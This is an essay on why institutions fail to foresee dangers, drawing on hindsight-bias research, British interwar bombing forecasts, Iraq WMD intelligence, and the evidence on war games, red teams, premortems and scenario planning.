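Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one. This outcome was different for each group, so three of the four were misled.

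| Outcome of the war | Probability given by people who were told no outcome | Probability given by people who were told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using four events. In every one, people gave the outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

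The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won gave this fact 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. Fischhoff suggests that people fit an outcome into what they already know as soon as they hear it, without noticing. This can make a neglected possibility look obvious afterwards, because the facts that point to it seem more important and the others less so.

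Raising an estimate after hearing the result can be reasonable, since a British victory is some evidence that the British had advantages. Fischhoff therefore told 80 more students an outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of people who had not been told. In a third experiment, students who knew an outcome had to guess how uninformed students had answered, and guessed 8.7 points too high. An inquiry has a similar task when it decides what an official should have foreseen.

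Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 people and a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures. In one, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other, by Pinto in 2024, had a very similar design and an almost identically worded summary, so the two may not be independent.

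Hindsight bias may partly reflect ordinary learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which the bias went together with better estimates about new items. Hindsight probably distorts judgement, but how much seems to depend a good deal on the setting.

People also judge the quality of a decision by its result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues tested 692 people for this habit in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. A general can therefore look unimaginative after losing a reasonable bet, or bold after winning a reckless one.

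Documents written before an event partly protect against hindsight bias. Knox's letter of January 1941, for example, shows that an air attack on Pearl Harbor was a concern months before it happened. But historians quote the letter because the attack took place, and they have little reason to look for equally serious letters about attacks that never happened.

### Collections of wrong predictions

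Lists of experts' mistakes, such as Foch's supposed remark about aeroplanes, have a similar problem because they leave out the many failed inventions that officials were right to ignore.

Suppose officials judge 1,000 inventions, of which 20 will prove important. They dismiss 970, including 10 of the important ones. Of these dismissals, 960 are correct, or about 99 per cent, but the officials miss half of the important inventions. Someone who reads a book that quotes only the ten bad dismissals cannot work out either proportion. The book would contain the same ten quotations whether the officials had judged 100 inventions or 100,000.

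These lists also tend to omit the money that enthusiasts wasted. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. It would have been able to fly for days without refuelling, but engineers could not make a reactor that was light enough and also shielded the crew from radiation, and President Kennedy cancelled the work. The project's backers had plenty of imagination, but the people who had called it impractical were right.

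Someone could equally well compile a book of failed promises, such as atomic aircraft and flying cars, and conclude that experts imagine too much. To find out whether experts more often imagine too much or too little, a researcher has to collect predictions before knowing how they turned out, or at least choose them by a rule that ignores the outcome.

### British fears of bombing

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and a leading member of the government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through" and that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from being bombed. British officials had been estimating the likely effects of air attack for about ten years. Richard Titmuss describes how they made these estimates in *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of his official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950).

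The calculation multiplied the tons of bombs an enemy might drop by the casualties expected per ton. The casualty figure came from German aeroplane raids on London in the First World War. The worst of these, on 13 June 1917, killed 162 people, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), an article on a British government history blog. In 1924 the Air Staff divided the 1,088 people killed or injured in sixteen night raids by an estimated 21 tons of bombs. They got 52 casualties per ton, rounded this to 50 and assumed that a third would die. The wartime figure for all of Britain was only 16 casualties per ton.

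Estimates of bomb tonnage rose as aircraft improved and Germany rearmed. In 1922 Lord Balfour spoke of 75 tons a day on London. In 1934 the Air Staff estimated that Germany might drop at most 150 tons in a day, and in 1937 it raised the figure to 644 tons. It also thought Germany might drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours of a war.

When the Committee of Imperial Defence considered compensation for air-raid victims in 1937, it assumed that a 60-day attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, as Titmuss reports in *The Expected Consequences*. At 50 casualties per ton of bombs, that meant about 600 tons a day. The Home Office considered mass burials and burning bodies in lime, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

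Bombs, flying bombs, rockets and long-range guns killed 60,595 civilians in the United Kingdom during the whole war, according to an official table in the HyperWar Foundation's *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*. The 60-day forecast was about ten times the toll of nearly six years. Hansard (1944) lists zero civilian deaths from enemy action in Britain in 1939, when planners had expected the great attack.

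This comparison is a little unfair, because the forecast was for an all-out attack at the start of the war, which Germany never made. But the number of casualties per ton can be checked separately. Titmuss's later chapter *Arithmetic of Stress* puts it at between 15 and 20 for London and other large cities in 1940 and 1941, so the Air Staff's multiplier was about three times too high.

Some of the error was in the original numbers. The 1,088 casualties included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush to a shelter. Excluding those 158 people and using the official air war history's higher figure of about 24.5 tons lowers the ratio from 52 casualties per ton to 38. More than 40 per cent of the casualties came from two raids, and the bombing of a printing works alone accounted for 123 of them. An average from so few raids was a poor basis for predicting the casualties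 from thousands of tons of bombs.

The method also assumed that the last ton of bombs would hurt as many people as the first. But Titmuss points out that a city under heavy attack empties as people leave, die or go to hospitals elsewhere, so later bombs fall among fewer people.

Officials had a chance to correct the multiplier before the war. At the end of 1938 the Home Office raised it to 72 casualties per ton, using reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March. About six months later it received figures covering almost the whole of the Spanish Civil War, which showed 17.2 casualties per ton in the same city, very close to the rate British cities would experience. Titmuss could not establish whether all the departments concerned ever saw the new figures. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come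 from, which made it hard for them to question it.

The preparations probably saved lives and so made the forecast look less accurate. In the raids of 1940–41, outer London boroughs such as Hampstead had about a third of the casualty rate of central ones such as Bermondsey, which suggests moving people even a few miles helped. Even so, Titmuss thinks the gap between forecast and actual casualties is far too wide to explain on technical grounds. He blames uncritical use of old evidence, a lack of research on high explosive and a general overestimate of German air power.

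The same officials greatly underestimated homelessness. Bombing drove about 35 people from their homes for every civilian it killed, and by June 1941 it had made some 2.25 million people temporarily homeless. Officials had expected bombs to destroy houses on a vast scale but had given little thought to where the occupants would go. They had expected mass death and panic, and this seems to have drawn their attention away from the need to find beds, meals and furniture for survivors, who were fairly calm.

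A well-known scientific forecast also failed to mention homelessness. In June 1940 J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood predicted what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. A 1947 government book claimed that the real raid had exactly confirmed their figures for damage and casualties. But the raid involved 330 bombers and half as many bombs as they had assumed, so an exact match would have meant that their method was wrong.

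The other great fear was panic. In 1938 eighteen psychiatrists and other specialists told the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied three to four million cases in six months. The police asked for 17,000 soldiers to help control the crowds they expected to flee London. Titmuss searched thousands of government papers and found that these expectations rested on little more than instinct. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the ministry that bombing there had produced no marked increase in serious mental illness, and the predicted mass breakdown did not happen in Britain either.

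### What the fear bought and what it cost

In September 1939 the British government moved about one and a half million people, mainly children and mothers, out of the cities. More than half had returned by January because no bombs had fallen, but the evacuation system was ready when the raids began. Fear of the bomber also helped Britain get the radar stations and fighters with which it won the daylight battles of 1940. These preparations helped make Baldwin's prediction that the bomber would always get through partly false, although most bombers did get through at night that winter.

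The hospital preparations were less useful at first. In February 1939 the health minister, Walter Elliot, described plans to find about 200,000 beds within 24 hours, partly by sending patients home (Hansard, 1939). When war broke out, hospitals emptied about 140,000 beds for casualties who did not come. Ill people had trouble getting treatment while doctors and nurses waited, and the ministry admitted on 26 September that "difficulties and hardships" had arisen (Hansard, 1939). In November about 13,000 beds were still vacant in the affected County of London hospitals, though Elliot said that civilian patients could now use them (Hansard, 1939).

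Some of this spending was useful anyway. By October 1939 the emergency service had access to nearly 1,000 operating theatres and had set up a national blood transfusion service, according to the Science Museum Group's *The Emergency Medical Service*. The Health Foundation adds that staff moved freely between the two main types of British hospital for the first time, taking their knowledge with them.

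Gas masks were a more complete loss in hindsight, because Germany never dropped gas on Britain. Factories had made 19.5 million filter containers for them by the end of 1937. Meanwhile, the government had refused to pay for research on what high-explosive bombs do to buildings and people. That research would have cost far less than the masks and might have shown that the multiplier was wrong.

The fear of bombing may have done the most harm in foreign policy. Winston Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. According to the Cabinet minutes of 24 September 1938, during the crisis over Czechoslovakia, Neville Chamberlain had imagined a German bomber following his route as he flew home up the Thames. He had asked himself what protection Britain could give the thousands of homes below, and felt that the country was in no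 position to fight. That month General Hellmuth Felmy, whose air fleet would have done much of the bombing, reported that it could not achieve a decisive result from bases in Germany.

Fear of bombing was only one reason for appeasement. The British army was tiny, the Dominions did not want war, and many people in Britain thought Germany had genuine grievances. Historians disagree about whether Britain or Germany gained more from the year's delay. But Chamberlain's remark is good evidence that a vivid and greatly exaggerated danger affected his decision.

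### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated in a national intelligence estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country afterwards and reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

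The agencies had reasons to fear the worst. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had lied to inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than American intelligence had thought. The attacks of 11 September had then made analysts anxious not to miss another danger.

The new evidence was weak. The claim about mobile biological laboratories came largely from a defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let American analysts question. The CIA thought some aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that they were more likely for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau also disagreed with the nuclear judgement.

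In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that analysts had tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. By Bayes' rule, if finding a weapon would have raised the probability of a threat, then a competent search that found nothing must lower it, even if only slightly. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, made hundreds of visits and found no stockpiles, but this hardly changed the American view.

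US intelligence agencies could easily imagine that Iraq was dangerous, but had much more trouble imagining that Saddam Hussein had got rid of his weapons and was still behaving suspiciously, perhaps because he wanted Iran to think he had them. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would have made the agencies' 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs less certain but probably would not have reversed it. He may well be right, but a less certain estimate would have been more useful. It might not have prevented the war, since the Bush administration had been planning an invasion for months before the agencies wrote the estimate.

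### Missed dangers and false alarms

A false alarm is a costly preparation for a danger that never arrives or is much smaller than feared. Institutions can reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence before they act, but they will then miss more real dangers.

For a single danger, let p be its probability, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and C the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile on average if:

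p × s × L > C

If preparing costs £2 million and would entirely prevent a £100 million loss, it is worthwhile at any probability above 2 per cent. If the true loss is only a tenth of the estimate, as with the British bombing estimate, the probability has to be above 20 per cent to justify the same spending.

Suppose an institution receives 1,000 warnings, of which ten are real, with the same costs. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen under different standards of evidence.

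| Evidence needed before acting | Warnings acted on | Real dangers stopped | Cost of preparing | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | £0 | £1,000m | £1,000m |
| Strong | 15 | 5 | £30m | £500m | £530m |
| Moderate | 60 | 8 | £120m | £200m | £320m |
| Weak | 200 | 9 | £400m | £100m | £500m |
| None | 1,000 | 10 | £2,000m | £0 | £2,000m |

The moderate standard is the cheapest, but 52 of its 60 preparations are false alarms and it still misses two of the ten dangers. Critics could therefore accuse the institution of both overreacting and overlooking real dangers. An inquiry into one of the missed dangers would probably recommend acting on weaker evidence. In this example, following that advice would cost an extra £280 million in preparations to prevent one £100 million loss.

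False alarms can also do harm that the table leaves out. In one of Betts's examples, the Israeli chief of staff raised a false alarm in May 1973, which made it harder for him to get people to listen that October.

The cost of acting matters as much as the probability. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government should respond to a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. By the formula, this is right only if the response costs less than 1 per cent of the loss it would prevent. Questioning a suspicious scientist easily passes that test. Invading a country on the same odds is much harder to justify, because the war may cost a large share of the loss it was meant to prevent.

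### How accurate long-range forecasts are

Systematic studies avoid some of the problems with famous quotations by scoring a whole set of predictions. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described the military technology of 2020. They ended up with five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, the findings of a US Army project, and a novel by an army intelligence officer. From these they took 81 forecasts, mainly about land warfare, for example that robotic ground vehicles would be used as scouts.

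Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each scoring only those on subjects they knew. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the best-informed.

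The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

Kott and Perconti compare their results with earlier work. Albright (2002) examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and judged about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. He suggested that computing had been easier to predict because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. Fye and colleagues (2013), however, found that only 14 per cent of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead were successful.

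Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues required an event to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the event came between 2014 and 2026. If it came in 2010, they would count a failure, whereas Kott and Perconti would count a success because the technology existed by 2020. Forecasters seem to be much better at predicting what people will eventually build than when they will build it.

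The score of 0.76 may overstate the forecasts' accuracy. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts too vague to check and did not compare the result with what a simple rule would have achieved. They removed qualifications, changing "may be possible if research succeeds" to "will be available", which could make a careful forecaster look wrong. Civilian scientists employed by the US Army did the scoring two years before the target date.

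The most serious limitation, as Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count important technologies that nobody had forecast. They call failing to forecast such a technology "just as serious" as a wrong prediction. An institution could do very well on the 81 predictions and still be caught out by a technology that none of them covered.

Kott and Perconti deliberately left out forecasts about how armies would fight. In 1920 an officer could have predicted fast tanks with radios and scored well in 1940 without any idea of what ten armoured divisions would do to the French command. The studies suggest that people can often foresee a technology two or three decades ahead, but provide very little evidence on whether institutions can foresee its consequences.

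### When imagining more helps

More imagination usually helps when it adds a different possibility that somebody can easily check. A few questions in 1938 about families who would be bombed out of their homes might have led to better rest centres in 1940. A serious attempt to explain why Iraq might have no weapons of mass destruction would have taken only a few analysts' time.

Imagination is more likely to mislead when people add detail to a danger they already fear. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group to estimate the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, although two events together can never be more likely than one of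 them alone. The invasion made the break easier to picture, and the forecasters took this as a reason to think it more likely.

British planners made a similar mistake with bombing. They planned the coffins, lime and burial forms in detail, and each new plan made the attack seem more real, but none of them tested the figure of 50 casualties per ton. Imagining the consequences helped them decide what a city might need, but they needed more evidence from Barcelona to estimate how likely the attack was and how many people each bomb would kill.

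## Methods for finding what an institution has not considered

Telling officials to use more imagination does not help much. As Thomas Schelling wrote in a 1987 essay on war games, a person cannot list "the things that would never occur to him", however rigorous or imaginative he is (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things*, 2020).

Thomas Schelling described an impossibility theorem: a person cannot list the things that would never occur to him. This applies to one person working alone, and there are two ways around it. Someone else may think of the missing item, or a new question may remind the first person of something he already knows. For example, mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree for a car that won't start might have remembered the ignition system if someone had asked about it. Neither way is certain to work, because everyone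 in an institution may have overlooked the same thing.

Thinking of a danger is only the first step in preparing for it, and most methods help with only one or two steps.

### War games

In a war game, the organisers describe a starting situation and divide the players into teams that represent governments or commanders. Each team chooses a move without knowing the others' plans. Umpires work out the results, the teams move again, and afterwards everyone discusses what happened.

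Schelling thought games had several practical advantages, such as teaching people the streets of Berlin faster than a map does and letting them try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously. But he thought only one advantage was impossible to get from ordinary analysis. An analyst who writes both sides of a conflict can give the enemy only ideas he has himself, whereas a live opponent can do something the analyst has never considered. Players can also learn afterwards why the other side did not believe a statement they thought was clear.

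The evidence for war games comes mostly from individual cases, such as the Newport games that changed how American officers thought about carriers. In September 1964 senior officials, including the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, took part in a Pentagon game in which North Vietnam did not give up when it was bombed. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign the following March. The game had shown people with the power to act that bombing might fail, but it was not proof, since other players or umpires might have produced a different result.

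### Red teams

A red team has the narrower job of defeating a particular plan or defence. Its members study it as an enemy would, look for weak points, attack them on paper or in a trial, and report to somebody who can fix them. A trial can also make people take a danger more seriously, because an attack that has worked is harder to dismiss as far-fetched.

In 2002, the American armed forces held a large exercise called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so nobody could intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 simulated American ships. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do next. They had some reason to continue, since they had scheduled weeks of other trials with real troops. But the restrictions made the rest of the exercise a poor test of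 whether the American plan could survive a clever enemy.

A permanent red team may also have little influence. After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a department to argue against prevailing assessments. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters from Gaza took Israel by surprise. The New York Times reported that November that Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year before it happened and judged it beyond the group's abilities. *Have We Conquered the Failure of Imagination?*, published by the homeland security publication HSToday, cites the attack as another failure of imagination, but the officials knew of the possibility and gave it too little weight, despite having a department to challenge such judgements.

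### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure in 2007, and Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person privately writes down every reason he or she can think of.
4. The members take turns to read out one reason each until they have recorded them all.
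5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Klein cited the experiment as evidence that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for it by 30 per cent. Collins points out that the experiment did not show this, because the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

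Later experiments tested the premortem more directly. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reported that the method also lowered students' confidence in a plan for responding to a computer security breach, while imagining success did not. Students who worked in groups did no better or worse than those who worked alone. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and neither experiment checked whether the plans would have worked.

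Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring quality. They divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes with a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Because a premortem is meant partly to find risks that others miss, the researchers based the plan on a real project that had run into unexpected trouble. According to Collins, judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that used ordinary brainstorming. The premortem teams were also better at finding the dangers that had surprised the real project. This is the most encouraging result, although 101 people make only about 20 teams.

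People may also use a premortem to excuse themselves in advance. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but participants blamed more of their imagined failures on things they could not control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The participants were considering their own individual performance, so a team reviewing a military plan might behave differently. A war ministry's staff also should consider things outside their control, such as what the enemy might do.

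Real projects provide some weaker evidence. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run American nuclear facilities, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It concluded that they were good at revealing risks, but the reviewers' own industry already favoured the technique.

One of Klein's examples suggests that premortems might also help by making it acceptable to say something awkward. In a premortem for a military software project, a team member who had hardly spoken revealed that the program would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem remedied an information failure, since it brought out what people already knew rather than giving them a new idea.

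### Scenario planning and Tetlock's test

Scenario planning can help people think of possibilities by having them write several different accounts of the future instead of one forecast. They choose a decision and a date, identify the most important uncertainties, and combine them into a few contrasting stories. Then they ask how the decision would turn out in each story, and what early signs would show which story was coming true.

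In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig (2011) credits Peter Schwartz and others at the oil company Shell with showing in the early 1980s that several scenarios could be more useful than a single prediction. Singapore's government later built a scenario-planning programme that drew on their work. But analysts at the research organisation RAND, whom Danzig quotes, called the choice of any small number of scenarios "ultimately arbitrary". They used software to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and test a policy against them all. This reduces the arbitrariness, but the software can vary only the factors people put into it.

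Scenarios can also distort judgements of probability. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes often added up to well over 100 per cent.

Suppose an expert gives Quebec an 80 per cent chance of staying in Canada and a 20 per cent chance of leaving. She then considers three separate ways it might leave: after a recession, after a constitutional dispute or after a change of leader. Each seems plausible, so she gives each 15 per cent. Her estimates for leaving now add up to 45 per cent, but she still gives staying 80 per cent, so her probabilities total 125 per cent.

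The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes seem to have been more willing to believe each new story. In the fault-tree experiments, people made the opposite error and gave too little probability to causes missing from the list. An institution could reduce both errors by using scenarios only to add possibilities, then estimating all the probabilities together so that they total 100 percent.

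It is still unclear how much scenarios improve decisions. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop at which 12 people read two hopeful scenarios for 2045 and three historical case studies, then worked out how the world might have reached each future. The organisers thought the history broadened people's imagination and kept the discussion realistic, but they had no comparison group and recommended designing later workshops to test whether adding history helps.

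### Hired fiction writers

Some governments have also paid novelists to think of threats. The French defence ministry ran a project called Red Team from 2020 to 2023, in which science-fiction writers and illustrators invented conflicts set between 2030 and 2060. Scientists advised them, and military officers considered how France might respond. In one published story, a nation of pirates descended from climate refugees attacks a space elevator in French Guiana. The ministry kept some of the work secret.

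Novelists can suggest possibilities that officers might not, and published thrillers can influence officials more than threat reports do, as Tom Clancy's did with Richard Clarke. But the vivid detail a story needs can also make its events seem more likely than they are, so novelists are a better source of ideas than of probabilities. It will take decades to find out how many of the ideas that writers gave the French military were useful, and judging the method would also require counting the useless ones.

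### From a parcel drone to an agreed response

In December 2013, Amazon went on American television to show a small drone delivering a parcel. It said such drones would carry up to five pounds to customers within ten miles. Suppose an officer responsible for protecting military bases abroad had been watching.

The officer could begin by setting aside the demonstration's friendly purpose and noting only that a cheap, unmanned machine can carry about two kilograms to a chosen place and leave it there. An armed group might want to use one to deliver a grenade. It would need to obtain drones, learn to fly them and find a way to release the weapon, and each step would leave signs that somebody could watch for.

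The army could then agree in advance what each sign would lead it to do:

| Telltale indicator | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| An armed group films from hobby drones | Test whether guards at one base can detect and stop a small drone |
| Soldiers capture a drone that someone has altered to drop objects | Buy a few jammers and train the guards at the most exposed bases |
| A drone carries explosives in an attack anywhere | Equip every base in the region |

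One named officer with a small budget for collecting information should watch for these signs. The officer should report every three months, even if they have found nothing, and only their superior should be able to end the watch. Otherwise the watch may lapse when the officer moves to another post.

The Islamic State was publishing drone footage by August 2014. In October 2016, one of its drones exploded and killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it, and by early 2017 its drones were dropping small bombs on soldiers around Mosul, Iraq. The army in this example would have had about two years between the first indicator and the first deaths.

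The example makes the plan look good because the danger arrived. The officer could also have imagined drones that sprayed poison or started forest fires, and might have waited years without seeing any sign of them. The plan limits the cost of such false alarms by starting with a cheap test and spending large sums only when the evidence gets stronger.

### Danzig's case for planning to be wrong

All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the danger. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues that governments should also prepare for dangers that nobody has predicted. He thinks they trust forecasting far too much, though he does not want them to stop doing it.

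Danzig's main example is the US Department of Defense, which designs equipment that it may use for decades. In 1990 its planners did not foresee the breakup of the Soviet Union, the rapid rise of China or the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Danzig thinks better analysts would not have solved the problem, because small accidents can have huge effects. Al Gore probably lost the presidency in 2000 because of a badly designed ballot paper in one Florida county. He would probably not have invaded Iraq, so a military forecaster would have had to predict the ballot paper to foresee that war.

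Danzig recommends five changes:

1. Decide and buy faster, so that designers do not have to predict so far ahead, but leave some choices, such as software, until as late as possible.
2. Build factories that can switch to a different product.
3. Prefer equipment that soldiers can adapt to several kinds of war.
4. Buy more equipment that is meant to last only a few years.
5. Let different services and suppliers try competing solutions, even if this means some duplication.

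Vaccine research shows how an institution might prepare for a threat without predicting exactly what it will be. A detector for biological weapons may recognise only the germs on a list, and an attacker can use one that is not on it. Danzig describes a Pentagon research programme that demonstrated it could produce a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. Its planners had to guess that the danger would be a virus, but not which one.

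Adaptable equipment usually does each job less well than specialised equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialised vehicle scores 10 in the war its designers expected and 3 in any other, while an adaptable one at the same price scores 8 in any war. If p is the probability that the designers predicted the right war, the specialised vehicle is better on average only if 10p + 3(1 − p) > 8, so p must be above about 71 per cent. Danzig's advice therefore depends on how bad the forecasts are, and a country with one obvious enemy might sensibly specialise.

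One of Danzig's examples supports his argument less well than he thinks. From 2005 to 2008, roadside bombs caused between 50 and 80 per cent of American deaths in Iraq. The main types had appeared by 2004 or 2005, but the Pentagon took until late 2007 to act on a request for vehicles that could withstand them. Danzig blames a system built for a slower, more predictable enemy. But he also cites a National Defense University study which found that military leaders resisted buying the vehicles because they hoped such wars would soon be over. The delay was therefore largely a failure to act on an obvious danger, and a faster purchasing system would not have helped unless leaders were willing to use it.

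In a 2017 study replying to this argument, Kathryn McNabb Cochran and Gregory Tozzi called the choice between agility and prediction a "false dichotomy", according to Nextgov's *The future of prediction in an unpredictable world* (2017). They disagree with Danzig less than this suggests, because he also wants governments to do both. A factory that can switch products still needs someone to notice early that it should.

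### Whether American reforms made imagination routine

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission urged the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". Just after the attacks, the CIA had already set up a Red Cell, a small group that writes deliberately provocative analyses. In December 2004 Congress required the new director of national intelligence to establish a process for alternative analysis, which the law also called red-team analysis. The Department of Homeland Security brought in outsiders, including the thriller writer Brad Meltzer, to suggest how terrorists might attack.

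It is much harder to find out whether these procedures worked. In December 2005 the former commissioners graded the government's progress on 41 recommendations, but none of the grades was for imagination. They met again for the tenth anniversary of their report. In *Today's Rising Terrorist Threat and the Danger to the United States*, Gorton, Kerrey and colleagues (2014) ask whether the government had "institutionalized imagination" and defined the indicators of an impending attack. They call this "no easy feat", then turn to public complacency, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction without examining how often agencies used red teams or whether the results changed any decisions.

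Gorton and colleagues' findings on organisation are easier to check. The government had carried out most of the Commission's recommendations. But the number of congressional committees and subcommittees overseeing the Department of Homeland Security had risen from 88 to 92, although the Commission had asked Congress to cut it drastically. A former agency head told them that the country was at "September 10th levels" of preparedness for cyber attacks. He and the other senior officials they interviewed could evidently imagine the danger.

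In 2016 the RAND researchers Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce reported that the intelligence agencies had made little effort to test the structured techniques, such as red-team analysis, that they taught their analysts. In their small sample, papers that used these techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. This is modest evidence that the techniques broaden what analysts write, but it does not show that they prevent surprises.

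More recently, Robin Champ, a former head of strategy at the US Secret Service, wrote in HSToday that foresight is among the most underused capacities in government. She now works for a firm that offers strategic foresight, so she has an interest in saying so. Together, these accounts suggest that the government routinely ran some exercises of imagination but did not routinely check what they achieved.

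### Warnings that nobody has to answer

The main objection to all these exercises is that nobody has to act on their warnings. Clarke's 1998 exercise with the hijacked Learjet and Prételat's map exercise on the Ardennes both identified weaknesses that their governments left in place. Before 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration had its own red team, which tried to smuggle weapons and fake bombs through airport security. One of its leaders, Bogdan Dzakovic, told the 9/11 Commission that the team had succeeded up to 90 per cent of the time and that the agency had done little in response.

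A more recent case is Crimson Contagion, an exercise that the US Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August 2019. Federal, state and local officials responded to an imaginary flu epidemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. In October, a draft report described shortages of medical equipment and confusion over who was in charge. Covid-19 reached the United States about three months later, and many of the same problems appeared. Three months was too short to rebuild the country's supplies, but earlier exercises and reports had described similar weaknesses.

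Defenders of exercises can reply that exercises are useful even if nobody reads the resulting report. Schelling noted that they familiarise people with the system they will have to use, and officials who have practised together may work better in a real emergency. This is plausible for a crisis that resembles the exercise, but practice does not make up for a shortage of supplies such as masks.

Warnings are more useful if someone is required to answer them. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot force the Department of Transportation to accept its recommendations, but the secretary of transportation must by law reply in writing within 90 days, say whether the department will carry out each one, and give reasons for any refusal. A defence ministry could require the same kind of reply to the findings of its red teams and war games.

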